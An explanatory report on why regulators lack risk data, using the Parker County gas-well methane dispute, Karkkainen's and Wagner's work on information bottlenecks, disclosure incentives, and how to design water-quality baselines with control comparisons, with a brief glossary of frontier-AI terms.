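# Information deficits in regulation: why regulators lack data on risks, and how baselines and reporting duties can supply them

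## What regulators need to know, and what a baseline is

An information deficit is the gap between what a regulator needs to know to judge or limit a risk and what it does know. Such gaps arise wherever governments try to control hazards that firms create, such as those from pollution, chemicals, medicines and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Environmental law has long included tools for closing these gaps, and two matter most here. A reporting duty is a legal requirement to give specified information to a regulator or the public at specified times. A baseline is a measurement of conditions at a fixed date, kept for comparison with later measurements.

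### A water well in Parker County

In August 2010 a homeowner in Parker County, Texas, told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that natural gas had got into his water well. The pump had lost suction, the water fizzed indoors, and he could set it alight at the wellhead. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Response to Congressional Inquiry Regarding the EPA's Emergency Order* (2013) gives the chronology. The water well dated from April 2005. In June 2009 the company Range Resources began drilling for gas nearby, and in August it finished hydraulic fracturing (pumping water and chemicals into deep rock at high pressure to open cracks that release gas) and started production. About four months later the family noticed gas in the water. EPA tested two household wells in October 2010 and found 20.1 milligrams of dissolved methane per litre in one of them, twice the level at which the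 Department of the Interior advises owners to consider removing anything that could ignite the gas.

That chronology includes no methane measurement from before the gas well, so people's recollections have to serve instead. Neither the family nor the drillers of the water well had noticed gas in 2005, and the homeowner, Steve Lipsky (2014), recalled in a letter to a member of Congress that the water had been clean and drinkable. These recollections are some evidence, since fizzing water is hard to miss. But methane has no taste or smell, so a family could drink water with a few milligrams per litre for years without knowing it.

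The figure of 20.1 was enough to establish a danger of explosion, but it is compatible with quite different histories. The water may have held no methane until late 2009, which would make the gas company the obvious suspect. It may have held nearly as much since 2005, with the company having nothing to do with it. Or the level may have started at 12 and risen slowly as the household drew water from the aquifer.

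Two regulators drew opposite conclusions from this evidence. EPA relied on the distance between the wells, the timing, and a comparison of carbon isotopes (forms of the same element with different masses), which showed that the gas in the water was nearly identical to the gas from Range's well. In December 2010 it issued an emergency order against the company. The law required EPA only to identify the most likely contributor. Range answered that gas had been seeping into the aquifer from shallower rock long before it drilled. The Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, required definitive proof, and after a hearing in January 2011 it found that Range's wells had not contributed. When the Inspector General's staff asked what evidence would establish a connection, the Commission's staff said they did not know. EPA withdrew its order in March 2012, and Range agreed to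 a year of water testing.

Geologists investigated the source of the methane for years. Marfa Public Radio (2014) reported on a study that attributed it to faulty cement around gas wells. University of Texas at Austin's *Methane in Barnett Area Groundwater Naturally Occurring* (2018) describes five later studies, which used samples from more than 450 water wells and traced the methane to a shallow natural deposit called the Strawn. The university disclosed that it earns royalties from gas in the deeper Barnett Shale, where Range was producing, but this does not refute the chemical evidence. A single water sample from the spring of 2009 would have immediately ruled out some possible accounts of what happened, though it would not have identified the source of the gas.

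### What a regulator has to find out

Regulators, unlike scientists, usually cannot wait for better evidence, as Kysar and Salzman (2008) point out in *Foreword*, their introduction to a law-review symposium on environmental information. They give examples of the questions officials face: whether benzene emissions do serious harm, where and to whom; whether a control technology would bankrupt an industry; and how far a tax would cut energy use. If we add the question of responsibility, a regulator needs to know roughly five things.

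- It needs to know the hazard, meaning what harm a substance or activity can do and at what level. In Parker County this was the easy part: methane explodes and benzene, which EPA also found in the water, causes cancer.
- It needs to know the exposure: who comes into contact with the hazard, and with how much of it. Nine people lived in the two houses. How many other households had gas in their water was unclear when EPA acted.
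- It needs to know who or what causes the harm, because an order against the wrong firm protects nobody.
- It needs to know what control would cost, and to weigh that against the cost of the harm. Lipsky was paying $1,000 a month to have water trucked in, according to Malewitz and Satija (2014), in *Methane Inquiry Closes, but Questions Linger*.
- Once a rule or an order is in force, it needs to know whether it worked.

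EPA had decent answers to the first question and a partial answer to the second. The third took up most of the case. The last is the easiest to neglect because nobody has to answer it before a rule takes effect, and by then it may be too late to measure what conditions were like before the rule.

### Three kinds of deficit

Regulators lack answers for different reasons, and the reason determines the remedy.

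Information asymmetry is a deficit in which the firm has information that the regulator lacks. For its national study of fracturing and drinking water, EPA wanted to know how Range had drilled and run its wells. While the emergency order was in effect, Range refused to take part in the study or let EPA into its facilities. Range promised access to sites in Pennsylvania and operating data in the 2012 settlement, but the two sides had still not agreed on terms in August 2013, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General. Law can deal with an asymmetry by making the firm hand over what it has. Kysar and Salzman cite pollution permits, which require firms to submit emissions data and subject them to fines if the data are missing or false.

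Shared ignorance is a deficit in which neither side has the information, because nobody has produced it. EPA's *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (2016), a briefing on the finished national study, counts 1,606 chemicals associated with fracturing. The agency had chronic oral toxicity values, which estimate the harm from swallowing a substance over a long period, for only 173 of them, about 11 per cent. Some manufacturers may hold unpublished tests, so part of this gap may be asymmetry. A duty to disclose cannot fill the rest until somebody runs the tests, and a firm has little reason to pay for a study that might count against its own product. Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004) refers in its subtitle to the failure of environmental law to produce needed information on health and the environment.

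In a third kind of deficit, the data exist but are scattered across agencies and archives, or their collectors measured different things in different ways. Wiseman (2012), in *Hydraulic Fracturing and Information Forcing*, describes how the US Geological Survey tried to assess water quality in drilling regions from existing datasets. These held 754,000 samples from 78,000 groundwater sites and 32,000 surface-water sites. Most of the samples record ions, the dissolved salts whose levels rise when briny waste from a gas well reaches fresh water. They are much less useful for detecting the chemicals that drillers add to fracturing fluid, and Wiseman notes that current concentrations of many of those chemicals in groundwater are unknown. More reporting would not help much unless the agencies first agreed on what to measure and how.

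Shared ignorance can also be permanent. A laboratory that neglected to test a chemical this year can test it next year, but nobody can now sample the water as it was in Parker County in the spring of 2009.

### Meanings of "baseline"

In this report, a baseline must be a measurement with a recorded date and method, so that later observers can compare their results with it. The site does not have to be untouched. Wiseman argues that surveys are worth doing even where drilling has begun, because they let scientists assess any further pollution. A late baseline is weaker than an early one, but it still provides a known starting point.

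Economists also use "baseline" to mean an estimate of the world without a proposed rule, which nobody can measure. American agencies compare this counterfactual baseline with the world under the rule to weigh the rule's costs and benefits. *Baselines*, a guide from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, stresses that the baseline differs from present conditions, since technology, prices and other rules would change things anyway. In 2012, for instance, EPA proposed limits on greenhouse gases from new coal-fired power plants and estimated both costs and benefits at zero, because it expected nobody to build such plants with or without the rule.

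The two baselines can be used together. Suppose a water well held 2 milligrams of methane per litre in 2008 and 20 in 2010, after a company had drilled for gas nearby. The change from the 2008 baseline is 20 − 2 = 18. Suppose similar wells far from any drilling rose from 2 to 6 over the same years, perhaps because of a drought. Then 6 is a reasonable counterfactual baseline for the first well, and the estimated effect of drilling is 20 − 6 = 14. This estimate also relies on the 2008 measurements, which show that the wells started with the same methane level.

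Such estimates are open to dispute. EPA's 1997 review of the Clean Air Act estimated the Act's benefits at between $6 trillion and $50 trillion. The Mercatus Center objects that EPA's scenario without the Act had six metropolitan areas with dirtier air than Bombay, and that the agency ignored other reasons why air might have improved. No record could settle that objection, because the scenario is hypothetical. A dated water sample can also be wrong, but a critic can check how the laboratory handled it.

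Lawyers and officials also speak of "baseline requirements", meaning the least that a firm must do. This report calls that a minimum standard. For example, the legal limit for benzene in American public water supplies is 5 micrograms per litre. EPA found 6.84 in one of the Parker County wells, which is more than a public supplier may deliver. Comparing the well with the limit does not show whether its water had got worse.

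### Levels and changes

A report gives a level, and comparing it with a baseline shows whether that level has changed. After the settlement, Range sampled 20 wells every three months for a year. Of roughly 80 samples, one exceeded 10 milligrams of methane per litre, and the next sample from that well was below that level. The results were useful to the families who drank the water, although the EPA Office of Inspector General found that EPA had not approved the sampling methods and that Range had left out one of the two original wells because of a lawsuit. Even flawless sampling would not have shown the state of those 20 wells in 2008.

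The Railroad Commission had a longer series of measurements. Malewitz and Satija report that methane rose between 2010 and September 2013 in five of the seven water wells it monitored. Rob Jackson, a geoscientist at Stanford University, thought the rise was a reason to keep monitoring, but the Commission judged the evidence insufficient to implicate Range and planned no further investigation. It had taken its first sample after the gas well was drilled, so it could tell that the water was still changing but not what the water was like before drilling.

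A larger survey from Pennsylvania shows why the starting point matters for methane. Molofsky, Connor and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Methane Sources in Groundwater in Northeastern Pennsylvania*, analysed samples taken from 1,701 water wells in Susquehanna County between 2008 and 2011, ahead of drilling at specific planned gas wells. Methane was detectable in 78 per cent of the water wells. About 3.4 per cent exceeded 7 milligrams per litre, the level at which the state recommends action. The share was 3.7 per cent among the 322 water wells within a kilometre of an existing gas well and 3.3 per cent among the other 1,379, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some of the authors worked for Cabot Oil and Gas, which was a party to a gas investigation in the county, so readers may want independent confirmation. But if the figures are even roughly right, a high reading near a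 gas well is poor evidence against the driller without a reading from before drilling.

Jackson's own group had reached a different result in the same region. Holzman (2011) reports in *Methane Found in Well Water Near Fracking Sites* that the group sampled 68 water wells in 2010, about two years after fracturing began there, and found that methane rose sharply with proximity to gas wells. Both studies compared places near drilling with places farther away, which cannot separate the effect of a gas well from the effect of the terrain. Terrain mattered a good deal in Susquehanna County, where water wells in valleys made up about half of the sample but 88 per cent of the readings above the state's action level. Testing the same water wells before and after drilling would remove most of this difficulty.

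EPA found that water-quality data from before and after fracturing were generally lacking across the United States. Congress had asked for the national study in 2009. Seven years later, the agency concluded that fracturing can affect drinking water under some circumstances and gave examples from every stage of the process, but it could not estimate how often this happens.

### Karkkainen's article

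Much of the thinking about how to close such gaps goes back to Bradley Karkkainen, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. His *Bottlenecks and baselines* (2008), written for the symposium that Kysar and Salzman introduced, treats missing information as a bottleneck in environmental regulation and examines how lawmakers can design rules so that firms supply it. One device he discusses is the penalty default, a rule that treats a firm unfavourably until it produces information. Kysar and Salzman also credit him with warning that information alone has not been enough to make government decisions environmentally sound where the law leaves agencies without clear directions for using it. His *Framing Rules* (2008) describes the first generation of American environmental law as a long series of commandments, each forbidding a particular discharge beyond a particular limit. A regulator who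 writes law that way needs a great deal of information for every limit.

### Terms from artificial intelligence

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to face the same information deficits. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that make them are called frontier developers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators use it as a rough stand-in for capability because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion.

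A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model, the tests it ran for dangerous abilities and other faults, and the safeguards it added. Developers usually publish one when they release a model. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI system inside the company, whether or not the system is ever released. Outsiders cannot test a system without access to it, so they mostly know about its internal use only what the developer chooses to disclose or is legally required to.

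## Finding out why the data are missing

When an agency has no data on a chemical, its officials usually cannot tell why. The manufacturer may have withheld a study or never run one. The agency may have lacked the power to request data, or had that power and never used it. An official who guesses wrong can make the problem worse, because a duty to hand over existing studies gives a firm that has none a reason not to start one.

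### How the bottleneck forms

In *Framing Rules*, the companion article to "Bottlenecks and Baselines", Karkkainen explains the information bottleneck in seven propositions, which run roughly as follows.

1. In a market economy the law allows an activity unless some rule specifically prohibits or restricts it.
2. The government may restrict an activity only for good cause.
3. Whoever wants the restriction, usually a regulatory agency, has to justify it.
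4. The agency must show with scientific and technical data why a restriction is necessary, and why the one it chose is better than the alternatives.
5. Firms can challenge that justification in court. An agency that fears losing tries to answer all the data that interested parties submit when it invites comments, so its analyses grow longer and longer.
6. Firms have little reason to help an agency find hazards, since what they provide may lead to regulation. Once the agency has proposed a rule, they often do have a reason to produce information, because it may weaken, delay or overturn the rule.
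7. Rule-making therefore turns into a contest, in which firms can slow the agency down by producing nothing, by withholding what they have, or by choosing what to show.

Karkkainen does not think anyone intended this. He blames an old belief that expert officials could collect all the relevant facts at little cost. Most of the steps are defensible on their own, and few people would want a government that could ban things without giving reasons. But together the steps put the burden of proof on the party with the worst access to the evidence.

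Even an ordinary rule requires a lot of information. To limit discharges into rivers, EPA works through one pollutant and one industry at a time. For each pair it needs to know what materials go into the process, what chemistry produces the pollutant and what equipment could capture it. Karkkainen thinks this is why the agency spent more than thirty years mostly on the pollutants that industry releases in the largest volumes, and was slow to address toxic ones released in small amounts. Starting with the largest discharges was also reasonable in itself.

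How firms respond to a proposed rule can help an investigator find out why data are missing. If a company submitted no data on a chemical for ten years and then files four studies during the comment period, it either had them already or could have produced them earlier.

To show the scale of the problem, Karkkainen pointed to the 82,000 synthetic chemicals on EPA's inventory in 2008, only a small fraction of which had gone through even basic toxicity screening. EPA's July 2025 inventory lists 86,862 chemicals, of which 42,578 (49 per cent) are in use, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA releases July 2025 TSCA Inventory* (2025). The 82,000 therefore probably included many chemicals that were no longer sold. Neither count shows how many chemicals lack data.

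In *Commons Ignorance*, Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, collected older estimates of how much safety data was missing. In 1984 no toxicity tests existed for more than 38,000 substances, about 80 per cent of the toxic substances in commerce. In the late 1990s three organisations estimated what share of the chemicals produced in the largest volumes lacked basic safety data. The manufacturers' association estimated a third, EPA roughly half, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, 71 per cent. The campaigners had looked for results in the major databases, while the manufacturers had reviewed a sample of 100 chemicals. The two sets may not have been comparable, but if they were, part of the difference could be tests that companies had run and not published, though even the manufacturers counted a third of the chemicals as lacking data.

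### What a firm can expect from a test

Suppose that testing a solvent costs its manufacturer $1 million. There is a 10 per cent chance that the result leads to a rule costing the firm $50 million, and a 90 per cent chance of a clean result, which is worth $2 million in extra sales. In millions of dollars, the firm's expected gain from testing is

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 − 1 = −4.2

so it does better by not testing. Now suppose that an undetected hazard would cost the public $200 million. Without a test, the expected harm is 0.1 × 200, or $20 million. If the test is reliable and the rule removes the hazard completely, testing prevents that harm at an expected cost of $6 million: $1 million for the test and $5 million for compliance. The test is a bargain for society, but a loss for the firm that would have to pay for it.

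If a firm puts the chance of a bad result at p, it expects to gain 2(1 − p) − 50p − 1 = 1 − 52p from testing, which is positive only when p is below about 1.9 per cent. A firm that reasons this way tests only the products it is almost sure are safe, so a regulator who relies on volunteered results sees a sample that makes products look safer than they are.

A government grant that paid for the test would not persuade the firm to run it, since the firm would still expect to lose $3.2 million. A penalty of more than $4.2 million for having no data would give it enough reason to test. Penalty defaults are based on this idea, and *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) illustrates them with five examples from American law.

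The figures are invented, but Wagner gives reasons to expect real ones to be lopsided in the same way. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Mary Lyndon, she points out that a test that finds no harm rarely shows that a product is safe. It may show that rats that swallowed a substance did not get cancer, but not what happens to people who breathe it. Buyers cannot easily check a manufacturer's safety claims or compare them with a rival's, so they seldom pay more for them. A bad result does lasting damage, even when nobody knows how well it applies to humans. Most screening tests also give false alarms by design. If the test in the example wrongly flagged one safe product in twenty as harmful, the firm's expected loss would rise from $4.2 million to about $6.5 million.

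Lawsuits also discourage manufacturers from studying their products, because an injured person generally has to prove that the product caused the injury, and the manufacturer's own research may be the best proof available. Wagner argues in *Commons Ignorance* that regulators make this worse, because a firm that volunteers bad news is more likely to face fines and tighter restrictions than to be rewarded. She describes several manufacturers that avoided research on their products. Johnson & Johnson, for example, received 150 complaints of the more serious kind about its tampons between 1975 and 1980, but a court later found that by the time of trial the company had not studied whether tampons were connected with vaginal infections.

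Ignorance was not always profitable. The manufacturer of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, did little safety research and lost early lawsuits over birth defects. Later studies found that the drug caused such defects extremely rarely, if at all, so better research at the start might have saved the company a lot of money. Wagner's cases also come largely from litigation, so they would not include companies that tested a product, found a fault and quietly fixed it.

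Comparing products under different laws gives better evidence for her argument. Medicines, food additives and pesticides have much fuller toxicity data than other chemicals, and their makers generally need a licence to sell them. Among pesticides, the worst gaps were in products already on sale when the stricter licensing laws took effect. In 1984, 38 per cent of pesticides still had no toxicity information. The science was much the same for old and new pesticides, which suggests that the legal requirement explains much of the difference in data.

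The calculation changes again if a firm can test in private and hide a bad result. It then pays $1 million for the test, gains an expected $1.8 million from clean results, and comes out $0.8 million ahead. Shared ignorance becomes an information asymmetry. But if exposure of a hidden study would cost the firm $100 million, and the chance of exposure is above 8 per cent, the firm is better off not testing. Heavy penalties for concealment, without any duty to test, can therefore discourage firms from testing. Wagner's proposed reforms include both penalties for concealing safety information and incentives to produce it.

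### Why one firm's data matter to the others

Now suppose five companies make the solvent. If one tests it and the result is bad, the rule will apply to all five. The expected cost of compliance is then 5 × $5 million, or $25 million, of which $20 million falls on companies that did not order the test.

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) analyses this as a game among firms. A company cannot take back facts it has given an agency, and the agency can use them to design limits for the whole industry. The companies therefore have a collective interest in everyone keeping quiet. In the model, two firms each choose whether to stay silent or reveal what they know about their industry. The payoffs are illustrative, with firm A's listed first.

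| What the firms do | Firms with the same interests | Firm B gains from regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A reveals, B stays silent | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| A stays silent, B reveals | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| Both reveal | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

When the firms have the same interests, each does best by copying the other. If B stays silent, A gets 10 for staying silent and 8 for revealing; if B reveals, A gets 0 for staying silent and 6 for revealing. Silence can last only if each firm trusts the other to stay silent. On these numbers, A should reveal unless it is at least 75 per cent sure that B will stay silent.

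In the right-hand column, B would gain from a rule, perhaps because compliance would cost B less than A. B therefore reveals its information regardless of what A does. If A expects this, A also reveals its information and gets 4 instead of 0. A regulator can look for a firm in B's position, or try to create one by giving more favourable treatment to the first firm that comes forward.

Something like this happened in the 1970s, when makers of aerosol sprays opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. But one of them, S.C. Johnson Wax, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Few of its sprays contained them, and it had had a water-based alternative for two decades, so a ban would hurt it less than its competitors. Its announcement showed officials that a ban was feasible.

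Employees can also have different interests from their employers. When the US Food and Drug Administration was building a case for regulating tobacco, its chemists ran hundreds of tests to find out whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes, and learned nothing useful. Industry informants were much more helpful, and one confirmed that the technology existed to make tobacco without nicotine.

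Firms that share information with regulators may face retaliation from others in their industry. A former executive of a large retail company told Coglianese and colleagues that after the company cooperated with regulators, others in the industry withheld support on later legislation, and competitors occasionally tried to delay its new construction. The researchers therefore recommend keeping sources confidential, though this is in tension with the principle that agencies should regulate in the open. They also warn against relying on a single firm, whose information may be accurate and still favour a rule that burdens its rivals. Their cases show that firms can be persuaded to talk when an industry has been silent, but are poor evidence of how often this happens, because there is little to write about when every firm stays silent.

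### When silence looks bad

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made the well-known argument that firms will disclose without compulsion. Suppose five companies sell products that differ in safety. Buyers who knew how safe each product was would pay $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 for them. Each company knows its own product's quality and can prove it at no cost. If all five stay silent, buyers offer the average, $60. The two best companies then publish their test results to get their full price. Buyers realise that the remaining products are worth $60, $40 or $20 and lower their offer to $40, so the company with the $60 product publishes too. The offer falls to $30, and the company with the $40 product publishes. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can infer that its product is worth $20.

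Economists call this unravelling. It fails if disclosure is expensive enough. If publishing costs $15, the company worth $40 stays silent, because publishing would raise its price by only $10. Unravelling also fails when buyers cannot verify the results, which is the problem Wagner describes with safety claims. And it does little to make companies disclose pollution, because the people who buy the solvent usually don't drink the water near the factory, so they have no reason to lower their offer.

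Ignorance causes a subtler failure. Suppose that there are ten companies, two at each level of safety, and that one of each pair has never tested its product. The five untested companies have nothing to publish, and their products are worth $60 on average. The tested companies worth 100, 80 and 60 publish as before. Buyers cannot distinguish the tested companies worth 40 and 20 from the untested ones, so they offer every silent company the same price:

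(5 × 60 + 40 + 20) ÷ 7 ≈ $51

Bad companies gain by keeping quiet. If testing is rare, firms that know about a hazard can hide among those that do not.

A regulator may be worse placed than these buyers. A buyer can assume the worst about a silent company and pay less, but an agency that must justify a restriction with scientific data usually cannot rely on the absence of a study. When Range refused to take part in EPA's study of fracturing, people could draw their own conclusions (though a company in a legal dispute has other reasons to refuse), but the Railroad Commission wanted definitive proof. Voluntary disclosure is most likely where firms must know the answer, where outsiders can check it, and where someone with power over the firm is allowed to hold its silence against it. If one of these conditions is missing, the law may be able to supply it.

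### Too much information

Firms can also defeat an agency by giving it more information than it can use. Wagner (2010) calls this information capture, the use of information to control or dominate a regulator's decisions. She traces it to "filter failure", the failure of Congress and the courts to require any filtering of incoming information. Courts commonly limit the length of written arguments, but Wagner (2011) points out in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that administrative law has no provisions that regulate the flow of information or ensure that participants can keep up with it. Some doctrines that courts developed to keep decisions in the open have unintentionally given participants a reason to overwhelm the system.

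Karkkainen's account of judicial review implies that agency staff have to read and answer submissions, because an agency that ignores one risks losing in court. Suppose that a trade association files 5,000 pages, most of them copied from existing studies. If an official can deal with ten pages an hour, the filing takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. A residents' group that wants to respond has to work through the same pages with fewer people.

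A large filing is not, by itself, good evidence of bad faith. A company's lawyers may file everything they have because they fear losing the right to rely on it later, and agencies often ask for detail. Page limits, standard forms and compulsory summaries help whatever the motive. A large filing also does not prove that the firm has withheld nothing, since 5,000 pages may still omit the one damaging study.

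*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, takes the criticism further, arguing that rules which force firms to supply information produce too much of the wrong kind instead of relieving bottlenecks. If so, another reporting duty would make an overloaded agency's position worse. The objection is much stronger against broad duties to report everything that might be relevant than against a request for a particular missing number, such as the methane level in the Parker County well before drilling.

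### Causes inside the agency

Sometimes a firm could supply the data, but no official has asked for them. Since the late 1980s, American factories have reported their toxic releases each year to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. According to Karkkainen, the first reports shocked both regulators and company officers. Many said they had no idea how much was being released, because nobody had ever asked.

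Data may also be missing because the law doesn't require anyone to collect them. When Wagner wrote *Commons Ignorance*, federal law required groundwater testing only at active municipal dumps and hazardous waste sites, and where groundwater supplied public drinking water. None of these requirements covered a private household well like the one in Parker County.

Agencies that want information from firms may lack the power to compel it. Coglianese and colleagues note that an American agency can compel disclosure only where Congress has authorised it, and that the Food and Drug Administration had no general subpoena power in its tobacco case. A firm that receives a subpoena can usually contest it through several stages of review. Compulsion also tends to produce narrow answers, because the firm supplies exactly what the agency requested. This is little help to officials who do not yet know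 what to request.

Rules about the quality of evidence can have a similar effect. Kysar and Salzman describe a dispute over the Data Quality Act and government guidelines on peer review. Supporters say these measures keep agencies to sound science. Critics reply that filling every gap to that standard may cost so much that the agency in effect cannot regulate.

Shortages of money and staff also limit the data regulators can collect. In 1999 EPA's research budget was about $500 million, compared with about $13 billion for the National Institutes of Health, according to *Commons Ignorance*. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Toxic Substances Control Act, reports that EPA is still falling further behind its legal deadlines for chemicals and may have its resources cut.

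One of those deadlines concerns new chemicals, which a company cannot start making until EPA has reviewed them. The agency has 90 days, which it can extend to 180. The American Chemistry Council (2026), which represents manufacturers and wants faster reviews, counted 446 chemicals under review in January 2026, of which 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 at least a year. The count does not show whether EPA had too few staff or the companies had sent too little data. Either way, the companies have a strong reason to complain, because they cannot sell until the agency decides. But a shortage of staff benefits the manufacturer of a chemical already on the market, so an agency should not expect industry to object in that case.

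Officials may also prefer not to find problems. Karkkainen's evidence comes from environmental impact statements, which federal agencies must publish before taking any action that would significantly affect the environment. A full statement typically takes 18 months to three years and costs several million dollars. Agencies produced about 2,000 a year in the early 1970s and about 500 a year by the 1990s. In some 50,000 other cases a year, they wrote a shorter assessment concluding that the effects would not be significant. Karkkainen infers from the decline that agencies had learned to avoid full statements. He adds that this often did some good, because agencies redesigned projects to keep the damage below the threshold for a full statement. But counting statements would still have revealed little about how much damage remained.

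The reluctance is probably strongest after a rule has taken effect. Biber (2011), in *The Problem of Environmental Monitoring*, points out that environmental law depends on regular ambient monitoring, or measurement of the environment itself, to assess whether current policies work. But an agency that pays for this monitoring may discover that its rule has failed. Karkkainen sees little incentive by then for either firms or officials to learn more. Firms have paid for compliance and fear that new data will reopen the matter, while officials treat the problem as solved and move on to the next one.

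### Matching the remedy to the cause

An investigator can often narrow down why data are missing with little effort before anyone drafts a rule. Court files, insurers and foreign regulators may hold a study that a manufacturer has not mentioned. A private conversation with one company may reveal more than a formal letter to its trade association. The investigator can also check in an afternoon whether the agency has ever used its existing powers.

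Data can be missing for several reasons at once. In Parker County, a subpoena might have obtained what Range knew about its wells, but it could not have produced a methane reading that nobody had taken.

| Cause | Typical sign | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A firm withholds data it has | Studies surface in lawsuits, leaks or late comments on a proposed rule | Duty to hand over existing data, with penalties for concealment |
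| Testing does not pay | No data anywhere, but good data on similar products that need a licence | Duty to test, or worse treatment for firms without data |
| An industry keeps quiet together | Firms give the same refusal or answer only through their association | Better treatment for the first firm to disclose, and protection for sources |
| Firms send too much | Long filings that staff cannot digest | Page limits, standard forms and summaries |
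| Collectors used different methods | Plenty of records that nobody can compare | Common definitions, units and methods |
| The agency lacks legal power | Firms refuse and face no consequence | New legislation |
| The agency lacks money or staff | Unread reports and missed deadlines | More funding, or fewer and simpler questions |
| The agency prefers not to know | It has the power and the money but does not ask | Compulsory monitoring, preferably by an independent body |

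## Setting a baseline: what to measure, when and against what

When an investigation shows that the data are missing, someone has to collect them. This is harder for a baseline than for most measurements because people may rely on it ten years later, in a dispute nobody foresaw, when they can't repeat the sample. Most of the work therefore consists of decisions that should come before any sampling.

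### The steps in order

Several American states, for example, have written these decisions into law for tests of water wells near gas drilling. *Responding to Landowner Complaints of Water Contamination from Oil and Gas Activity* (Cranch, Holden and colleagues, 2014) compares the rules of five states that required such tests before drilling.

1. Choose the quantity. It should bear on a decision that somebody will have to make. If the fear is an explosion, the quantity is methane. If the fear is a leak of wastewater, chloride is a good choice, because the salty water that comes up with the gas is usually full of it and it travels with groundwater without reacting much. An indicator like chloride is far cheaper than a test for every possible contaminant, but it misses any leak that isn't salty.

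2. Fix the definition and the boundary. "Methane near drilling" needs a unit, a rule about which wells count, and a distance. Ohio and Illinois chose 1,500 feet and North Carolina 5,000 feet, which takes in about eleven times the area. Cranch and colleagues could find no scientific basis for any of the distances. They would also measure from waste pits and chemical stores, since a leak may start there and not at the wellhead.

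3. Measure before the activity grows. Colorado and Wyoming want the first sample within the 12 months before drilling, and North Carolina wants it at least 30 days before. A single sample gives the level on one day. Several samples over a year also give the ordinary range, and a later reading is hard to interpret without one. USGS's *Overview of groundwater quality in the Piceance Basin, western Colorado, 1946--2009* (2013), a study by the US Geological Survey, warns that without information on natural variation it is difficult to identify changes that people may have caused.

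4. Measure comparison sites at the same time and in the same way. They should resemble the main sites in geology and terrain but lie far enough away to escape the activity. The five states' rules cover only water close to the gas well, so somebody else has to pay for the distant samples.

5. Record the method and its error. The record should show who took the sample, how, which laboratory analysed it and the smallest amount the laboratory could detect. If that amount is 0.0002 milligrams per litre and the laboratory finds nothing, the right entry is "less than 0.0002", not zero. Wyoming also asks for notes on smell, colour and bubbles.

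6. Store the raw data, meaning each reading with its place and date. An average, or a statement that the water met the legal limit, is no use to a later analyst who needs to group the wells differently or throw out one faulty batch. Colorado posts the results on its agency's website.

7. Set the rules for revision before anyone knows whom a revision would favour. They should say who may change the baseline and for what reasons (a laboratory error, for instance, but not an inconvenient result), and they should keep the old figures on file beside the new ones.

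The states also disagree about how often to retest. Contamination can take months or years to reach a water well, so a baseline may be of little use without later tests.

| State (rules as of 2014) | Water sources to test before drilling | Tests required afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Up to four within half a mile | After 6–12 months and again after 60–72 months |
| Illinois | All within 1,500 feet | After 6, 18 and 30 months |
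| North Carolina | Within 5,000 feet | At least two within 24 months of the start of production |
| Ohio | Within 1,500 feet of a horizontal well | None |
| Wyoming | Up to four within half a mile; if there are more, a selection that the state approves | After 12–24 months and again after 36–48 months |

### Comparing changes with a control

A baseline shows how much a site has changed, but not why. To estimate how much of the change comes from the activity, an analyst can subtract the change at comparison sites, called controls:

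effect = (site after − site before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose that water wells near drilling average 5 milligrams of methane per litre before it starts and 7 afterwards, while distant wells go from 2 to 3 over the same period. The estimated effect of drilling is

(7 − 5) − (3 − 2) = 1

An analyst with only a survey taken after drilling would compare 7 with 3 and attribute 4 milligrams to drilling, even though most of that gap existed beforehand. An analyst with readings from before and after drilling, but only from the wells near it, would attribute 2 milligrams to drilling. Economists call the full comparison "difference in differences", and ecologists call it a before-after-control-impact design.

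The answer of 1 depends on the assumption that, without drilling, both groups of wells would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly, and it could be false in several ways.

Wells near drilling and the comparison wells may respond differently to the same weather. In Susquehanna County, Pennsylvania, most of the high methane readings came from wells in valleys. If the wells near drilling are mostly in valleys and a drought affects valleys more, some of the apparent effect of drilling is due to the drought.

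Drilling may also affect the distant wells through a shared aquifer. If it caused half of their rise of 1, the natural change was only 0.5, and the true effect on the nearby wells is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 rather than 2 − 1 = 1. Using controls that are themselves affected by an activity makes the activity look safer than it is.

The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of milligrams or the same percentage. Methane rose by 1 milligram, or 50 per cent, in the distant wells and by 2 milligrams, or 40 per cent, in the nearby ones. If a drought raises methane by the same percentage everywhere, the nearby wells would have reached 7.5 without any drilling, and the estimated effect is 7 − 7.5 = −0.5. So the same four numbers can imply that drilling added methane or that it removed some, depending on how droughts affect methane levels. The formula can't be used to choose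 between these assumptions, but a hydrologist may be able to say which is more plausible.

The best available check is a longer record from before the activity. Suppose an earlier round of samples, taken as long before the baseline as the final readings were after it, averaged 4 in the nearby wells and 1.5 in the distant ones. Then the average in the nearby wells had already risen by 0.5 more than in the distant wells before drilling began. If the same difference would have appeared again without drilling, the estimated effect of drilling falls from 1 to 0.5. If both groups had changed by the same amount before drilling, the assumption would look much safer, though something else could still have affected only one group when drilling began. This is a good reason to take at least two rounds of samples before an activity begins.

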